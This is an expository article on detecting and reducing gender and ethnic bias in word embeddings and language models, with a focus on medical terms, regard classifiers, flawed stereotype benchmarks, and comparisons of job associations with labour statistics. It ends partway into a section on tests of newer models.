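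Removing the gender direction also leaves much of the gender information in place. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 1,000 words that had leaned most strongly male or female and had a program sort their neutralised vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before neutralising. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Some of the remaining gender information was not stereotype, since the most female-leaning words in the experiment included "breastfeeding", which was missing from the exempt list.

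The word list caused the largest errors. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, tested the extended list, which includes "wolf cub" and "au lait", on strongly gendered analogies. It preserved 16.5% of the appropriate analogies and 80.0% of the biased ones, roughly the opposite of the intended result. The researchers then kept the same removal step but changed how they chose the words. They calculated one direction from pairs such as "man" and "woman" and another from stereotyped pairs such as "doctor" and "midwife", and neutralised a word only if its component along the second was larger. This preserved 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the biased ones. However, their examples of appropriate and biased words came from the 2016 study, so the test relies on that study's judgements, including the one about midwives.

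Other researchers gave up the two-way split. In *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2019) sorted words into feminine, masculine, neutral and stereotypical. In *OSCaR*, Dev, Li and colleagues (2020) argued that subtracting the whole gender direction from word embeddings also erases information worth keeping. They instead separated gender from specific concepts, such as occupations.

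Recent work on language models gives each job word two scores, one for factual gender and one for stereotype. "Waitress" is female by definition, whereas "nurse" is female only by stereotype. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) measured how much each score influences a model's choice between "he" and "she" after a sentence opening such as "The salesperson laughed because". In Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the weight was 0.262 for stereotype and 0.333 for factual gender. An erasure method that does not protect factual gender reduced these weights to 0.084 and 0.157, respectively. The paper's own method, which tries to protect factual gender, reduced them to 0.140 and 0.209. It preserved more factual gender but also left more stereotype, which suggests that the model stores the two close together. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*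 (2025) also found that standard erasure greatly reduces a model's reliance on factual gender, and offers a method that maintains or increases that reliance.

### Diseases graded by sex ratio

None of these schemes has an obvious place for osteoporosis, which is much more common in women but is not female by definition. Gray and Wu (2025), in *Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models*, graded conditions by how unevenly they affect the sexes. The first grade has a ratio of at least 99:1 and includes prostate, testicular, ovarian and breast cancer. The second, at least 3:1, adds conditions such as colour blindness and osteoporosis. The third has a ratio of at most 1.25:1 and includes meningitis and cellulitis. Conditions with ratios between 1.25:1 and 3:1 have no grade.

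The SD-WEAT measure builds on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks whether one set of words is closer than another to a given group's terms. SD-WEAT puts all the male and female terms in one pool. It then runs the test 100 times, each time on four terms drawn at random and split into two pairs. The score is the standard deviation of the 100 results. If gender makes no difference to how a model represents the diseases, swapping "she" for "he" should change little and the score should be low.

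| Model | At least 99:1 | At least 3:1 | At most 1.25:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.900* | 0.833* | 0.553 |
| BERT | 0.537 | 0.555* | 0.938 |
| LegalBERT | 0.400* | 0.200 | 0.749 |
| BioBERT | 0.727* | 0.608* | 0.558 |
| GPT-2 | 0.449* | 0.248 | 0.588 |
| BioGPT | 0.912* | 0.596* | 0.447* |

An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level. The ideal pattern is an association in the first two grades and none in the third. GloVe, trained on general web text, and BioBERT, trained partly on medical abstracts, both show this pattern. BioGPT, another biomedical model, also has a significant association for the conditions that affect both sexes about equally.

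Readers can conclude little from a high score alone. BERT's highest score and BioGPT's lowest are both for the balanced conditions, but only BioGPT's is significant. The second grade also includes every condition in the first, and these make up more than half of it, so its score does not show whether a model has learned the link between osteoporosis and gender. Because the scores are standard deviations, they also don't show the direction of a link. A model that linked prostate cancer with women and ovarian cancer with men would get the same score as one that linked them correctly.

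As a control, Gray and Wu paired the sex-linked diseases with ethnic terms, which should show no association, but BERT produced a significant one. They also tested hereditary diseases that are more common among Finns and Ashkenazi Jews. An exempt list would not help with these, because no disease is part of the meaning of "Finnish". Any rule for ethnicity in medicine therefore has to rest on evidence about patients.

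### Changing the doctor's pronoun and leaving the patient's

The other way to handle medical text is to sort gendered pronouns by the kind of person or thing they refer to. Schaefer and Roberts (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, did this with 379,000 medical abstracts from 1965 to 1980. A large language model found the noun each pronoun referred to and classified that noun as a patient or trial participant, a named person, an occupation, an author, an animal or something else. The team changed the pronoun to a form of "they" only if it referred to an occupation. For example, in a 1968 abstract about a surgeon who spends "most of his time" performing abortions, they changed the phrase to "most of their time".

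They left patients' pronouns unchanged because a patient's sex can matter medically, as it does in prostate or ovarian cancer. The label "patient" took priority, so a surgeon who was ill counted as a patient. In a check against human labels, 99% of the pronouns the model labelled as occupational were correct, and it found 97% of all occupational pronouns.

The changes affected 1,400 abstracts, 0.4% of the total. Schaefer and Roberts then continued training BERT on the edited abstracts and, separately, on the originals. They tested both versions on 50 later sentences with the pronoun blanked out, ten for each of five job words. The version trained on the edited text, called MOBERT, filled the blank with "they" or a related form in 70% of the sentences, compared with 4% for the version trained on the originals. The figure was 40% for BERT without any medical training and 20% for PubMedBERT,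 which was trained on the whole collection of abstracts.

MOBERT chose the neutral form in all ten sentences for "physician" and "surgeon" but in only three of ten for "nurse". The team attributes this to frequency, because "physician" appeared 298 times in the edited abstracts and "nurse" 64 times. But "practitioner" appeared 68 times, and MOBERT chose its neutral form in six of ten sentences. With ten sentences per word, the gap between "nurse" and "practitioner" could easily be chance. BERT's original association between "nurse" and "she" may also have been harder to shift.

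The test measured only pronouns. It did not check whether MOBERT still connects ovarian cancer with women, although preserving that connection was the reason for leaving references to patients unchanged. Schaefer and Roberts also describe how their rule could damage a sentence about the relationship between "a female surgeon and her partner". The surgeon's gender is the subject of that sentence, and changing "her partner" to "their partner" would make it less clear.

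### Four hard cases

**Breast cancer in men.** Men account for about 1% of breast cancer cases, so the disease just falls within the 99:1 grade. Gray and Wu placed it on the female side but warned that anyone worried about overlooking male patients should want a low score. In their review *Male Breast Cancer*, Iftikhar, Burr and colleagues (2026) expected 2,800 new cases among American men in 2025. Men typically see a doctor six to nine months after symptoms appear, and in one survey of 411 patients, 61% did not believe that men could get the disease. In American data from 2004 to 2014, five-year survival was 77.6% for men and 86.4% for women, and a difference remained after researchers adjusted for treatment and other factors. Late diagnosis probably contributes, but Iftikhar and colleagues also describe biological differences between the tumours. A word list cannot distinguish the accurate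 association between breast cancer and women from the false belief that only women get it, which may delay treatment.

**Prostate cancer in transgender women.** "Prostate cancer" is on the 2016 list as a gender-specific term, and every rater accepted it as the male counterpart of ovarian cancer. But the disease depends on having a prostate, and surgeons do not remove the prostate in gender-affirming surgery, as *Prostate Cancer Screening Uptake in Transgender Women* explains. Loria, Gilbert and colleagues (2024), in *Incidence of prostate cancer in transgender women in the US*, found that transgender women's risk was 2.56 times lower than that of cisgender (non-transgender) men. The remaining risk is still real, but most screening guidelines do not mention transgender women. According to *Do we urologists know enough about gender minorities with prostate cancer?*, the cancer had already spread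 in six of 11 published cases, though doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so the true share may be lower. It is safer for a medical model to link the disease to the organ and treat gender as a strong but imperfect clue to who has a prostate.

All ten crowd workers called "midwife : doctor" a stereotype, and "midwife" is not on the exempt list. "Obstetrics" is on the list, although biology determines only the sex of the patients, who are the same for midwives and obstetricians. The exemption therefore also protects any association between women and working in obstetrics. Most midwives are women, but whether the word "midwife" should lean female for that reason is a question about employment statistics that its definition can't answer.

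"Nurse" can also mean to breastfeed. The 2016 team knew this, but their embedding did not separate that sense from the job, so neutralising "nurse" removed gender from both. The embedding may also exaggerate the word's association with women. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that "nurse" and "doctor" both leaned slightly female in Wikipedia's co-occurrence counts, at −0.190 and −0.135 on their scale. In the embedding trained on that text, "nurse" moved to −1.047 and "doctor" to −0.059. They attribute increases like the one for "nurse" to indirect association.

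### Who should draw up the list?

Researchers who have drawn up lists disagree even about simple words. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated clothing as neutral, while *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) protects "bikini" as a word with a gendered meaning. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, re-examined an earlier study of the word lists used to measure bias. That study mainly argued that the lists can themselves be biased, so researchers should check the reasons behind them before using them. A public vote would not solve the problem in medicine, because if most people believe that men cannot get breast cancer, they would list it as exclusively female. Gray and Wu let healthcare professionals decide whether an association is desirable for a particular use, which seems right for diseases, but clinicians have no special authority on whether "midwife"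 is a stereotype.

People can still dispute a classification after expert review, as happened with American veterans' benefits. The PACT Act presumes that "reproductive cancer of any type" in certain veterans results from their service, and ProPublica reported that officials had added male breast cancer under that heading. In September 2025 the Department of Veterans Affairs ended the presumption for men with breast cancer, who now have to prove the connection to their service themselves, but kept it for women. Its spokesman defended the change on the basis of definition, telling Texas Standard that the previous administration had "falsely classified male breasts as reproductive organs". Democrats on the House Veterans' Affairs Committee focused instead on the cause of the disease, objecting that the evidence linking toxic exposure to cancer applies to both sexes.

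If a list of gendered words wrongly includes a word, a bias test skips it and a debiasing method leaves its stereotype in place, as happened with "diva" and "hostess". If the list wrongly leaves a word out, the test counts sound knowledge as bias and the method may erase it. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended neutrality in cases of doubt. They had web search in mind, where an embedding might rank a computer science student called John above an identical one called Mary, and neutrality does little harm there. In a diagnostic tool, the same policy could weaken the link between ovarian cancer and women, while exempting too many words could lead the tool to overlook a man with a lump in his breast. A list for medical use would be more useful if it recorded each disease's approximate sex ratio and the organ involved instead of marking the disease as gendered or neutral.

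## Can the surrounding sentence tell a stereotype from a topic?

A word list gives "hysterical" the same label whether a writer uses it to insult a woman or to praise a comedy. By classifying whole sentences, researchers can check whether a group term refers to people and how the sentence portrays them. Udagawa and colleagues did this for text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used to train many language models. Their method finds hostile passages better than counting words does, but it can miss flattering stereotypes. It may also mistake misfortune for disapproval, which is a concern for medical text.

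### From keyword to regard score

The team began with 97 keywords in ten classes, including religion, nationality, disability and race. The five keywords in the gender class are "female", "male", "nonbinary", "queer" and "trans". The team sampled more than 3 million English documents and searched them for sentences that contain a keyword.

A keyword doesn't always refer to people. "Asian" refers to people in "Asian visitors" but not in "Asian cuisine", and one sentence with "female" was about fireflies. The team therefore wrote a short definition for each keyword, such as "a person of Asian race/ethnicity", and had a large language model, Mixtral-8x22B, judge whether the keyword had that meaning in each of 1,000 sentences. They trained a much smaller model, RoBERTa, to reproduce these judgements so they could process far more text.

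Another small model then labels each remaining sentence's regard for the person or people as positive, negative or neutral. It learned from up to 50,000 sentences per keyword that a second version of Mixtral had labelled. The criteria mostly come from *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019), which introduced regard because sentiment, the overall tone of a text, can mislead. For example, a sentence about a kind man who died alone has a negative tone but shows the man in a good light. The paper's guidelines count working as a doctor as positive and working as a waitress as neutral. They also count being murdered by a neighbour as neutral, because it reveals nothing about the victim's character.

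The score combines two ratios. The frequency ratio compares how often a word appears in sentences about one group with the average for all the groups in the class:

Frequency ratio = P(word given group) / average of P(word given group) over the class

The regard ratio compares how often the sentences with that word and group have a particular regard label with the average for the three labels:

Regard ratio = P(label given word and group) / average of P(label given word and group) over the three labels

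Score = the smaller of the two ratios

The three label probabilities add up to 1, so their average is one third, and the regard ratio is three times the share of sentences with that label. The score is the smaller of the two ratios, so it can't exceed 3, and a very frequent word can't get a high negative score unless many of its sentences are negative.

In this invented example, the class contains only "female" and "male", with 100,000 sentences for each:

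| Word | Sentences with "female" | Sentences with "male" | Frequency ratio for "female" | Share of the "female" sentences with negative regard | Regard ratio | Negative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hysterical" | 30 | 10 | 1.5 | 60% | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| "pregnancy" | 300 | 100 | 1.5 | 5% | 0.15 | 0.15 |

For "hysterical", the frequency ratio is 0.0003 divided by 0.0002, which is the average of 0.0003 and 0.0001. The regard ratio is 0.60 divided by one third. The two words appear equally biased towards women on the frequency ratio alone, but their combined scores differ by a factor of ten.

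### What changed when regard was added

These are some of the words that scored highest for four of the groups:

| Group | Frequency alone | With positive regard | With negative regard |
|---|---|---|---|
| "arab" | palestinian, israeli, syrian | generosity, poets, hospitality | terrorist, bomb, civilians |
| "black" | starbucks, unarmed, custody | pulitzer, congresswoman, creatives | cops, breathe, misconduct |
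| "white" | supremacist, collar, settlers | educated, loving, teammates | supremacist, racists, mob |
| "chinese" | beijing, investors, epidemic | scientists, medicine, engineering | theft, debt, spreading |

Frequency alone mostly brings up place names and news topics. To check whether the new lists were closer to real stereotypes, the team compared them with SeeGULL, a collection of stereotypes about nationalities that human raters had reviewed. The 500 highest-scoring words contained 47% of the collection's negative stereotypes, up from 25% with frequency alone, and 25% of its positive stereotypes, up from 16%. The team published no comparable test for gender.

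They also tried removing negative sentences until these made up at most 1% of the sentences about each group. Before that, more than 20% of the sentences about white people were negative. Afterwards, the probability of "supremacist" in a sentence about white people fell to 19% of its original value, and that of "terrorist" in a sentence about Arabs fell to 46%. The probabilities of "generosity" and "hospitality" in sentences about Arabs rose to at most 112% of their original values.

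The method can keep a harmless sentence containing both "white" and "racist", such as a statement that not every white person is racist. But in one of the team's examples, it might remove a report of three white men who made racist comments while assaulting someone. That sentence describes a crime and makes no claim about white people in general. A filter that removes most such reports will reduce the association, but it will also remove accurate information.

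### How reliable are the labels?

The main weakness is that the labels come from another language model. Mixtral and the smaller model agreed on whether a keyword refers to people with an average Cohen's kappa of about 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a small manual check, people agreed with one another and with the models at similar levels, between 0.56 and 0.70. The smaller model therefore does this step about as well as people do, though people often disagree with one another.

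The evidence for the regard labels is weaker. The small classifier's F-score was 0.91 or 0.82, depending on the averaging method, but two versions of Mixtral had checked the test labels. The score therefore measures how closely the classifier matches Mixtral. If Mixtral mislabels how a sentence portrays women, the training and test labels may both contain the error, and the F-score won't reveal it.

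Some words in the negative lists suggest such an error. "Breathe" is on the list for "black", probably because of reports of police killings, and "wounded" and "civilians" are on the list for "arab". Sheng and colleagues' guidelines treat victims of violence as neutral, so either the classifier wrongly labeled descriptions of misfortune as negative, or the same sentences also contained accusations.

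The keywords also limit what the pipeline can find. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, criticise it for using only one keyword per group, whereas their own gender list has 142 word pairs. The pipeline's keyword for women is "female", so it ignores any sentence that refers to them only as "she", "woman" or "mother".

### What regard misses

"She died of ovarian cancer" has a negative tone, so a sentiment tool would probably score it as negative toward women. Under Sheng and colleagues' guidelines, its regard is neutral because an illness isn't a fault. A classifier that confuses sentiment with regard would rate oncology texts as hostile to patients, and a filter based on it would remove some of the text that links ovarian cancer with women.

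Correct labels would not solve the whole problem, because accurate medical statements can be unflattering. If a clinic reports that its male patients miss more appointments than its female patients, the statement expresses negative regard for men even if the records support it.

Stereotypes can also be neutral or flattering. A regard classifier would probably label "women are natural carers" as neutral or positive, although it is a sweeping claim about women's nature. *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings* (Shejole and Bhattacharyya, 2025) gives the example of the belief that Asians are good at maths, and cites psychological research showing that people who hold such a belief may treat someone in ways that bring out the behaviour they expect.

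Many stereotypes are flattering or neutral. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) reports that a sentiment classifier labelled 59% of the stereotypes in its large collection positive. The classifier had only two categories and counted neutral sentences as positive, so the share of flattering stereotypes is lower. Still, a filter that removed only negative sentences would leave most of the collection in place.

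Regard partly measures the status of a job. A corpus in which the men are doctors and the women are waitresses would show more positive regard for men, but one in which every driver is a man and every receptionist is a woman could show no difference if both jobs count as neutral. Sentiment is an even poorer guide here. In Sheng and colleagues' data, human ratings of sentiment and regard correlated at 0.95 for sentences that describe a person's reputation, but only 0.70 for sentences about work.

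### One person or a whole group

Udagawa and colleagues illustrate negative regard with a sentence that describes Debora Green as an American physician and "female Villain" who pleaded no contest to setting a fire in 1995. The negative-regard label is correct, but the sentence describes what one person did and makes no claim about female physicians.

In *GeniL*, Davani, Gubbi Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) measured how often this distinction matters. They took pairs of groups and attributes, such as "French" and "rude", from a multilingual version of SeeGULL and searched web text in nine languages for sentences containing both terms. Three people then labelled each of about 50,000 sentences. "My French friends think I am rude" makes no generalisation about the French. "People think the French are very rude" mentions a generalisation, and "as French they must be rude" promotes one.

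On average, only 5.9% of the sentences for each language promoted or mentioned a generalisation. In English the figure was 7.7%, with 6.0% promoting one and 1.6% only mentioning it. Counting every co-occurrence of such a pair as a stereotype would therefore overestimate the number of stereotyping sentences more than tenfold. Dividing every count by a fixed number would not correct this, because the rate varied widely between pairs and between groups.

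Classifiers can detect generalisations automatically, but not reliably. Davani and colleagues' best classifier scored 57.9 out of 100, where random guessing would score about 6, on a measure that combines the share of generalisations it finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The method covers only single sentences, so it misses the generalisation in a pair such as "I met a French man at the train station. Of course, he was rude!"

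Görge and colleagues grade the strength of a stereotype instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. One language model flags possible stereotypes, and a larger one records linguistic features such as how broad the generalisation is and whether the wording is positive or negative. A formula fitted to human ratings turns these features into a score between 0 and 1. All the detectors they compared did much worse on sentences from news, web pages and Wikipedia than on simple sentences from StereoSet. The team chose the news, web and Wikipedia sentences partly because the detectors disagreed about them, so the drop may be larger than for typical text. They also trained language models further on text with strong stereotypes removed and the groups balanced, but the models' scores on bias tests didn't consistently improve.

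Looking for generalisations helps separate claims about groups from claims about individuals, but it is less useful for separating medical claims from prejudiced ones, because medical knowledge consists largely of statements about groups. "Women develop lupus more often than men" and "women become hysterical more often than men" have the same grammar. Shejole and Bhattacharyya define a stereotype as an overgeneralisation about a group that a society widely endorses. Their dataset has a separate category for neutral facts, including sentences about professions that cite American labour statistics. To apply the definition, a person or model still needs to know whether a claim goes beyond the evidence, which is often impossible to tell from the sentence alone.

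A corpus can also carry a stereotype that no single sentence expresses. If every nurse in it is "she", a model may learn that nurses are women, although each sentence describes one real nurse. Udagawa and colleagues make the same point about news sentences that report protests against "racist white police officers". They consider such a sentence harmless in one article, but say it may promote a stereotype if sentences like it are greatly over-represented. Counts can show this imbalance, so analysts need them even when they have a good sentence classifier.

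### How human judges decide what is a stereotype

StereoSet, a collection of tests by Nadeem and colleagues, relies on the judgement of American crowd workers. For each of 321 terms, including 120 professions, workers wrote a sentence with a gap and three ways to fill it: a stereotype, an anti-stereotype and an unrelated word. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options were "soft", "determined" and "fish". Workers also wrote tests in which the options were whole sentences to follow an opening one. Five other workers then classified the options, and the team kept the 83% of tests on which at least three of them agreed.

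This procedure shows whether Americans recognise a belief as a stereotype, not whether the belief is accurate. A claim about women and lupus could pass if enough workers thought it was a common belief about women.

Nadeem and colleagues use the tests to score language models. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which a model finds the stereotype more likely than the anti-stereotype, and the ideal is 50. The language score is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful option to the unrelated one. The overall score combines them:

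Overall score = language score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

A model with a perfect language score that chose the stereotype 60% of the time would get 100 × 40 / 50 = 80.

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examines samples from StereoSet and three similar benchmarks. The title comes from a StereoSet test, meant to be about race, that opens with a remark about liking Norwegian salmon. The model then chooses between a sentence about an exchange student who stars in art shows and one about an exchange student who stars in the football team. Neither sentence is about Norwegians, and Norwegian is a nationality, not a race.

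Many tests compare things that are not alternatives. One swaps "lawyers" for "black people", a profession for a racial group. Another compares a construction worker's "wheelbarrow" getting stuck in the gravel with the worker's "wheelchair" getting stuck, and any model that has learned about building sites will rate the wheelbarrow as more likely. Others treat a fact, such as that most people in Afghanistan are Muslim, as a stereotype.

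The comparison can also miss the harmful belief. In "The mother was caring / mean", the model chooses between two descriptions of a mother. Blodgett and colleagues argue that the harmful belief is that mothers are more caring than fathers, and a test can detect that only by replacing "mother" with "father".

| Benchmark | Tests with no problems | Tests with no problems beyond spelling, grammar and similar errors |
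|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, gap in a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, following sentence | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, solvable from grammar | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, needs world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

Crowd workers wrote StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, while researchers wrote WinoBias and Winogender, which test whether a model links a pronoun to the right person. At least 90% of the crowdsourced tests had a problem more serious than careless typing, though that figure depends on the judgement of the four authors who labelled the tests.

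Blodgett and colleagues also question the ideal score of 50, because a model should usually assign a higher probability to a true statement than to a false one. For example, a test that offered "ovarian" and "prostate" to complete "The woman had ___ cancer" would penalise a model for correctly favouring "ovarian". A score of 50 is a sensible ideal only if the test's designers have first established that the two options should be equally likely.

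### Sentences without gendered words

Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, tried to build test sentences in which "she" and "he" should be equally likely. They used the Pile, a public corpus for training language models, to give each word a PMI-based score for its association with "she" and "he", counting co-occurrences within 10-word windows. From words with scores near zero, such as "time" and "work", they picked 500 at random and had ChatGPT write sentences containing one of these words and a pronoun. They then made a second version of each sentence with the other pronoun and used ChatGPT to remove unnatural pairs.

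Their final filter looked at the word with the strongest gender association in each sentence. The strictest version discussed here kept a pair only if that word's score was between −0.65 and 0.65, and 3,701 of 4,404 pairs of short sentences passed. The same filter removed more than half of the tests in WinoBias and Winogender because the job words had strong gender associations.

The team counted a model as neutral on a pair if it gave neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. Across the benchmarks, the 28 models were neutral on only about 9% to 41% of the pairs. Twenty-two of them favored "We appreciate that he's here" over the same sentence with "she." Filtering changed the results for the short sentences by at most 1.33 percentage points, and larger models were not consistently more neutral. Six computer scientists checked samples of the sentences and judged 97%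 of them neutral on average, so hidden stereotypes in the wording are unlikely to explain the result.

Pronoun frequency may be part of the explanation. A PMI-based score of zero means an even split only if "he" and "she" are equally common. If "he" were three times as common, a model that faithfully reproduced its training text would give the male version about three times the probability of the female one. It would then fail the test even if it didn't associate any other word in the sentence with men.

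Pronoun frequency cannot be the full explanation, because some models preferred "she". On the short sentences that passed the filter, female-leaning pairs outnumbered male-leaning ones by 58 percentage points for MPT 30B. For Mixtral-8x7B, male-leaning pairs led by 52 points. On the filtered WinoBias and Winogender tests, all the larger models preferred "he" by more than 40 points. The preference can also change with the sentence. AIhub's *Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (2024), a summary by the study's first author, reports that most models preferred "she" in a sentence about planning adventurous vacations every year.

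According to the summary, a model's preference for "We appreciate that he's here" could promote the view that society values men's company more. The test measures only which sentence a model assigns a higher probability, so it doesn't establish that effect. It shows that a model can strongly prefer one gender in a sentence with no strongly gendered words. An analyst who checks only the associations of individual words will miss this preference.

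## Is a job association correct if it matches employment figures?

Most nurses are women, so a corpus in which "nurse" appears mainly near "she" might be accurate. To check, researchers compare the gender association of each job word with the share of women in that job, usually taken from a national labour survey. Most of the well-known studies report a correlation, which shows whether jobs are in roughly the right order in the text, from most male to most female, but not whether the proportions are right.

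### Comparing embeddings with labour statistics

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) made the best-known comparison in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. They took ready-made GloVe embeddings trained on 840 billion tokens of web text and computed the usual cosine-based score for each job word, using eight female words, such as "she" and "daughter", and eight male ones. They then compared the scores with 2015 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Because the embeddings had no entries for phrases, the team shortened job titles like "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped those they couldn't shorten. Across 50 jobs, the correlation between the score and the percentage of women was 0.90. For 50 first names that both women and men use, the correlation with census data was 0.84.

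The team called these associations "veridical", meaning true to the facts. Their paper appeared in *Science* in 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. In the 2016 version, "bias" means any prior information a program relies on, and "prejudice" means a harmful bias, which people can identify only by its consequences. The team could therefore call an association veridical without claiming it was harmless.

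Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018) repeated the comparison in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, using official British figures for 62 occupations and embeddings trained on Wikipedia and newswire text. The correlation was 0.57, although the paper later gives it as 53%. "Secretary" was among the ten most male job words, perhaps because news agencies often write about secretaries of state.

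The team then removed the gender direction from the embeddings, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done, and the correlation fell to 0.178, which was not statistically significant. They presented this as a reduction in bias, whereas Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had taken the same kind of correlation as a sign that the embeddings contain facts about the world. Both interpretations fit the numbers, but they imply different answers to whether a program should keep what it has learned about the workforce.

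Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, extended the comparison back through the twentieth century. They averaged the vectors of the female words and of the male words, and measured how much closer each job word was to one average than to the other. In embeddings from Google News, this measure explained 46% of the variation in women's share of jobs in 2015, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68. (They put the shares on a logarithmic scale.)

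For the historical part, the team used a separate embedding for each decade, trained on American books and other texts, and compared its scores with census data. The scores were significantly related to women's share of jobs in every decade from 1910 to 1990. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, the average score moved towards neutral as women's share of the jobs rose. A score of −0.05 corresponded to a job with about 12% women, whichever decade the text came from. The team got the 12% by fitting the scores to the census figures, so the result shows that the relationship was stable over time but doesn't independently confirm that the text reflected the proportions accurately.

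Garg and colleagues found similar but weaker patterns for ethnic groups, which they represented by surnames. The job most associated with Hispanic surnames was "housekeeper", with Asian surnames "professor", and with white surnames "smith". "Smith" ranked first because it is also a white surname.

The studies used different jobs, so the correlations of 0.90, 0.68 and 0.57 can't be used to rank the three corpora by accuracy. A list with many extreme cases, such as "carpenter" and "hygienist", tends to produce a higher correlation than a list of jobs with a more even mix of men and women.

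### Why correlation is not accuracy

Suppose women make up 30%, 50% and 70% of the workers in three jobs. The table shows what three invented corpora might imply about the same jobs.

| Shares of women implied by the text | Correlation | Average error (points) | Average absolute error (points) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 50%, 90% | 1.00 | 0 | 13.3 | 2.00 |
| 10%, 30%, 50% | 1.00 | −20 | 20.0 | 1.00 |
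| 30%, 55%, 65% | 0.97 | 0 | 3.3 | 0.88 |

The corpus that implies 10%, 50% and 90% correlates perfectly with the employment figures, but two of its three figures are wrong by 20 points. The corpus that implies 10%, 30% and 50% also correlates perfectly, but all three of its figures are wrong by 20 points. The last corpus has the lowest correlation but is by far the most accurate.

The average absolute error catches the problem:

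Average absolute error = (1 / number of jobs) × sum of |share in the text − share in the workforce|

The vertical bars remove the minus signs. Without them, errors of −20 for one job and +20 for another would cancel out, as they do in the first row. An analyst should still report the signed average, because it shows whether the text has too few women overall. The slope of a straight line fitted to the points shows whether the text exaggerates the differences between jobs (a slope above 1) or understates them (a slope below 1).

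These measures need percentages. An embedding score of 1.2 isn't the percentage of nurses who are women, so it can be correlated with labour figures, but its error can't be measured in percentage points. Counts can be used to calculate a percentage, the share of a job's gendered mentions that refer to women.

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the Winogender tests, found a real case of high correlation and low accuracy. It compared counts of how often job nouns refer to women in a large collection of web news with American labour figures for 2015. The correlation was 0.67, about the same as in Google News, but the text understated women's share of most jobs. Women were 38.5% of managers but only 5.18% of the managers mentioned in the text.

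The error grew further when software used the counts. The study tested three programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to, and none ever matched "manager" with a female pronoun. A program that must give one answer each time can choose the majority every time, which reduces a minority of 38.5% to zero.

An error measure also needs the right reference. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) counted gendered words in sentences that mention any of 220 occupations in Dolma, the corpus used to train the first OLMo language model. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The paper measured bias by total variation distance, which for two genders is the absolute difference between two shares of women, in this case the share in the text and an even 50%. Healthcare support jobs scored 0.01, or almost no bias. But women hold most of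 these jobs in the United States, so compared with the workforce, the same text would have far too few women.

### Do models follow the workforce or people's beliefs?

Text might match labour figures only because people's beliefs about jobs roughly match them too. Garg and colleagues tested this with American crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job is. The ratings explained 66% of the variation in the Google News scores, compared with 41% for the labour figures on the same jobs. When the team put both into one regression, only the ratings significantly predicted the scores.

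The residuals, the parts that labour figures could not predict, were also correlated (0.65). When the embedding associated a job with women more strongly than those figures predicted, crowd workers tended to do the same. So at least some of what looked like information about the workforce in the embedding reflected people's beliefs about it.

In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) found a similar pattern in four language models released that year. They wrote 15 ambiguous sentences, such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", and asked each model who was late. They swapped the pronoun and the order of the two jobs to make 60 versions, and gave each version to each model three times. The models were 6.8 times as likely to choose the stereotypically female job as the male one when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times as likely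 to choose the stereotypically male job as the female one when it was "he".

The team then compared how often the models chose each job with people's ratings of the jobs and with American labour figures. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of job pairs that two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For "he", tau was 0.67 with the ratings and 0.50 with the labour figures. If there are no ties, the lists agreed on about 84% and 75% of the pairs. For "she", the two values were nearly the same, at 0.49 and 0.46.

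The design also favours the ratings somewhat, because the team used them to choose the jobs. The labour figures have a different problem: the model should match the probability that "she" refers to a given job, which can differ from that job's share of women. Suppose 46% of doctors and 87% of nurses are women, and the doctor and the nurse are equally likely to be late. The chance that "she" is the doctor is then 0.46 / (0.46 + 0.87), or about 35%. A model that chose "doctor" 35% of the time would be calibrated, but its rate would be 11 points below the labour figure. Kotek and colleagues report that the models chose stereotypically male jobs for "she" less often than the labour figures would suggest, and some of that gap would appear even in an accurate model.

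### Tests of newer models

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) examined the same question in ten later models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It avoided the problem of paired jobs by prompting the models to write the opening of a story whose main character has a given occupation. Each model wrote 75 openings for each of 106 occupations, and software inferred the character's gender from the name.

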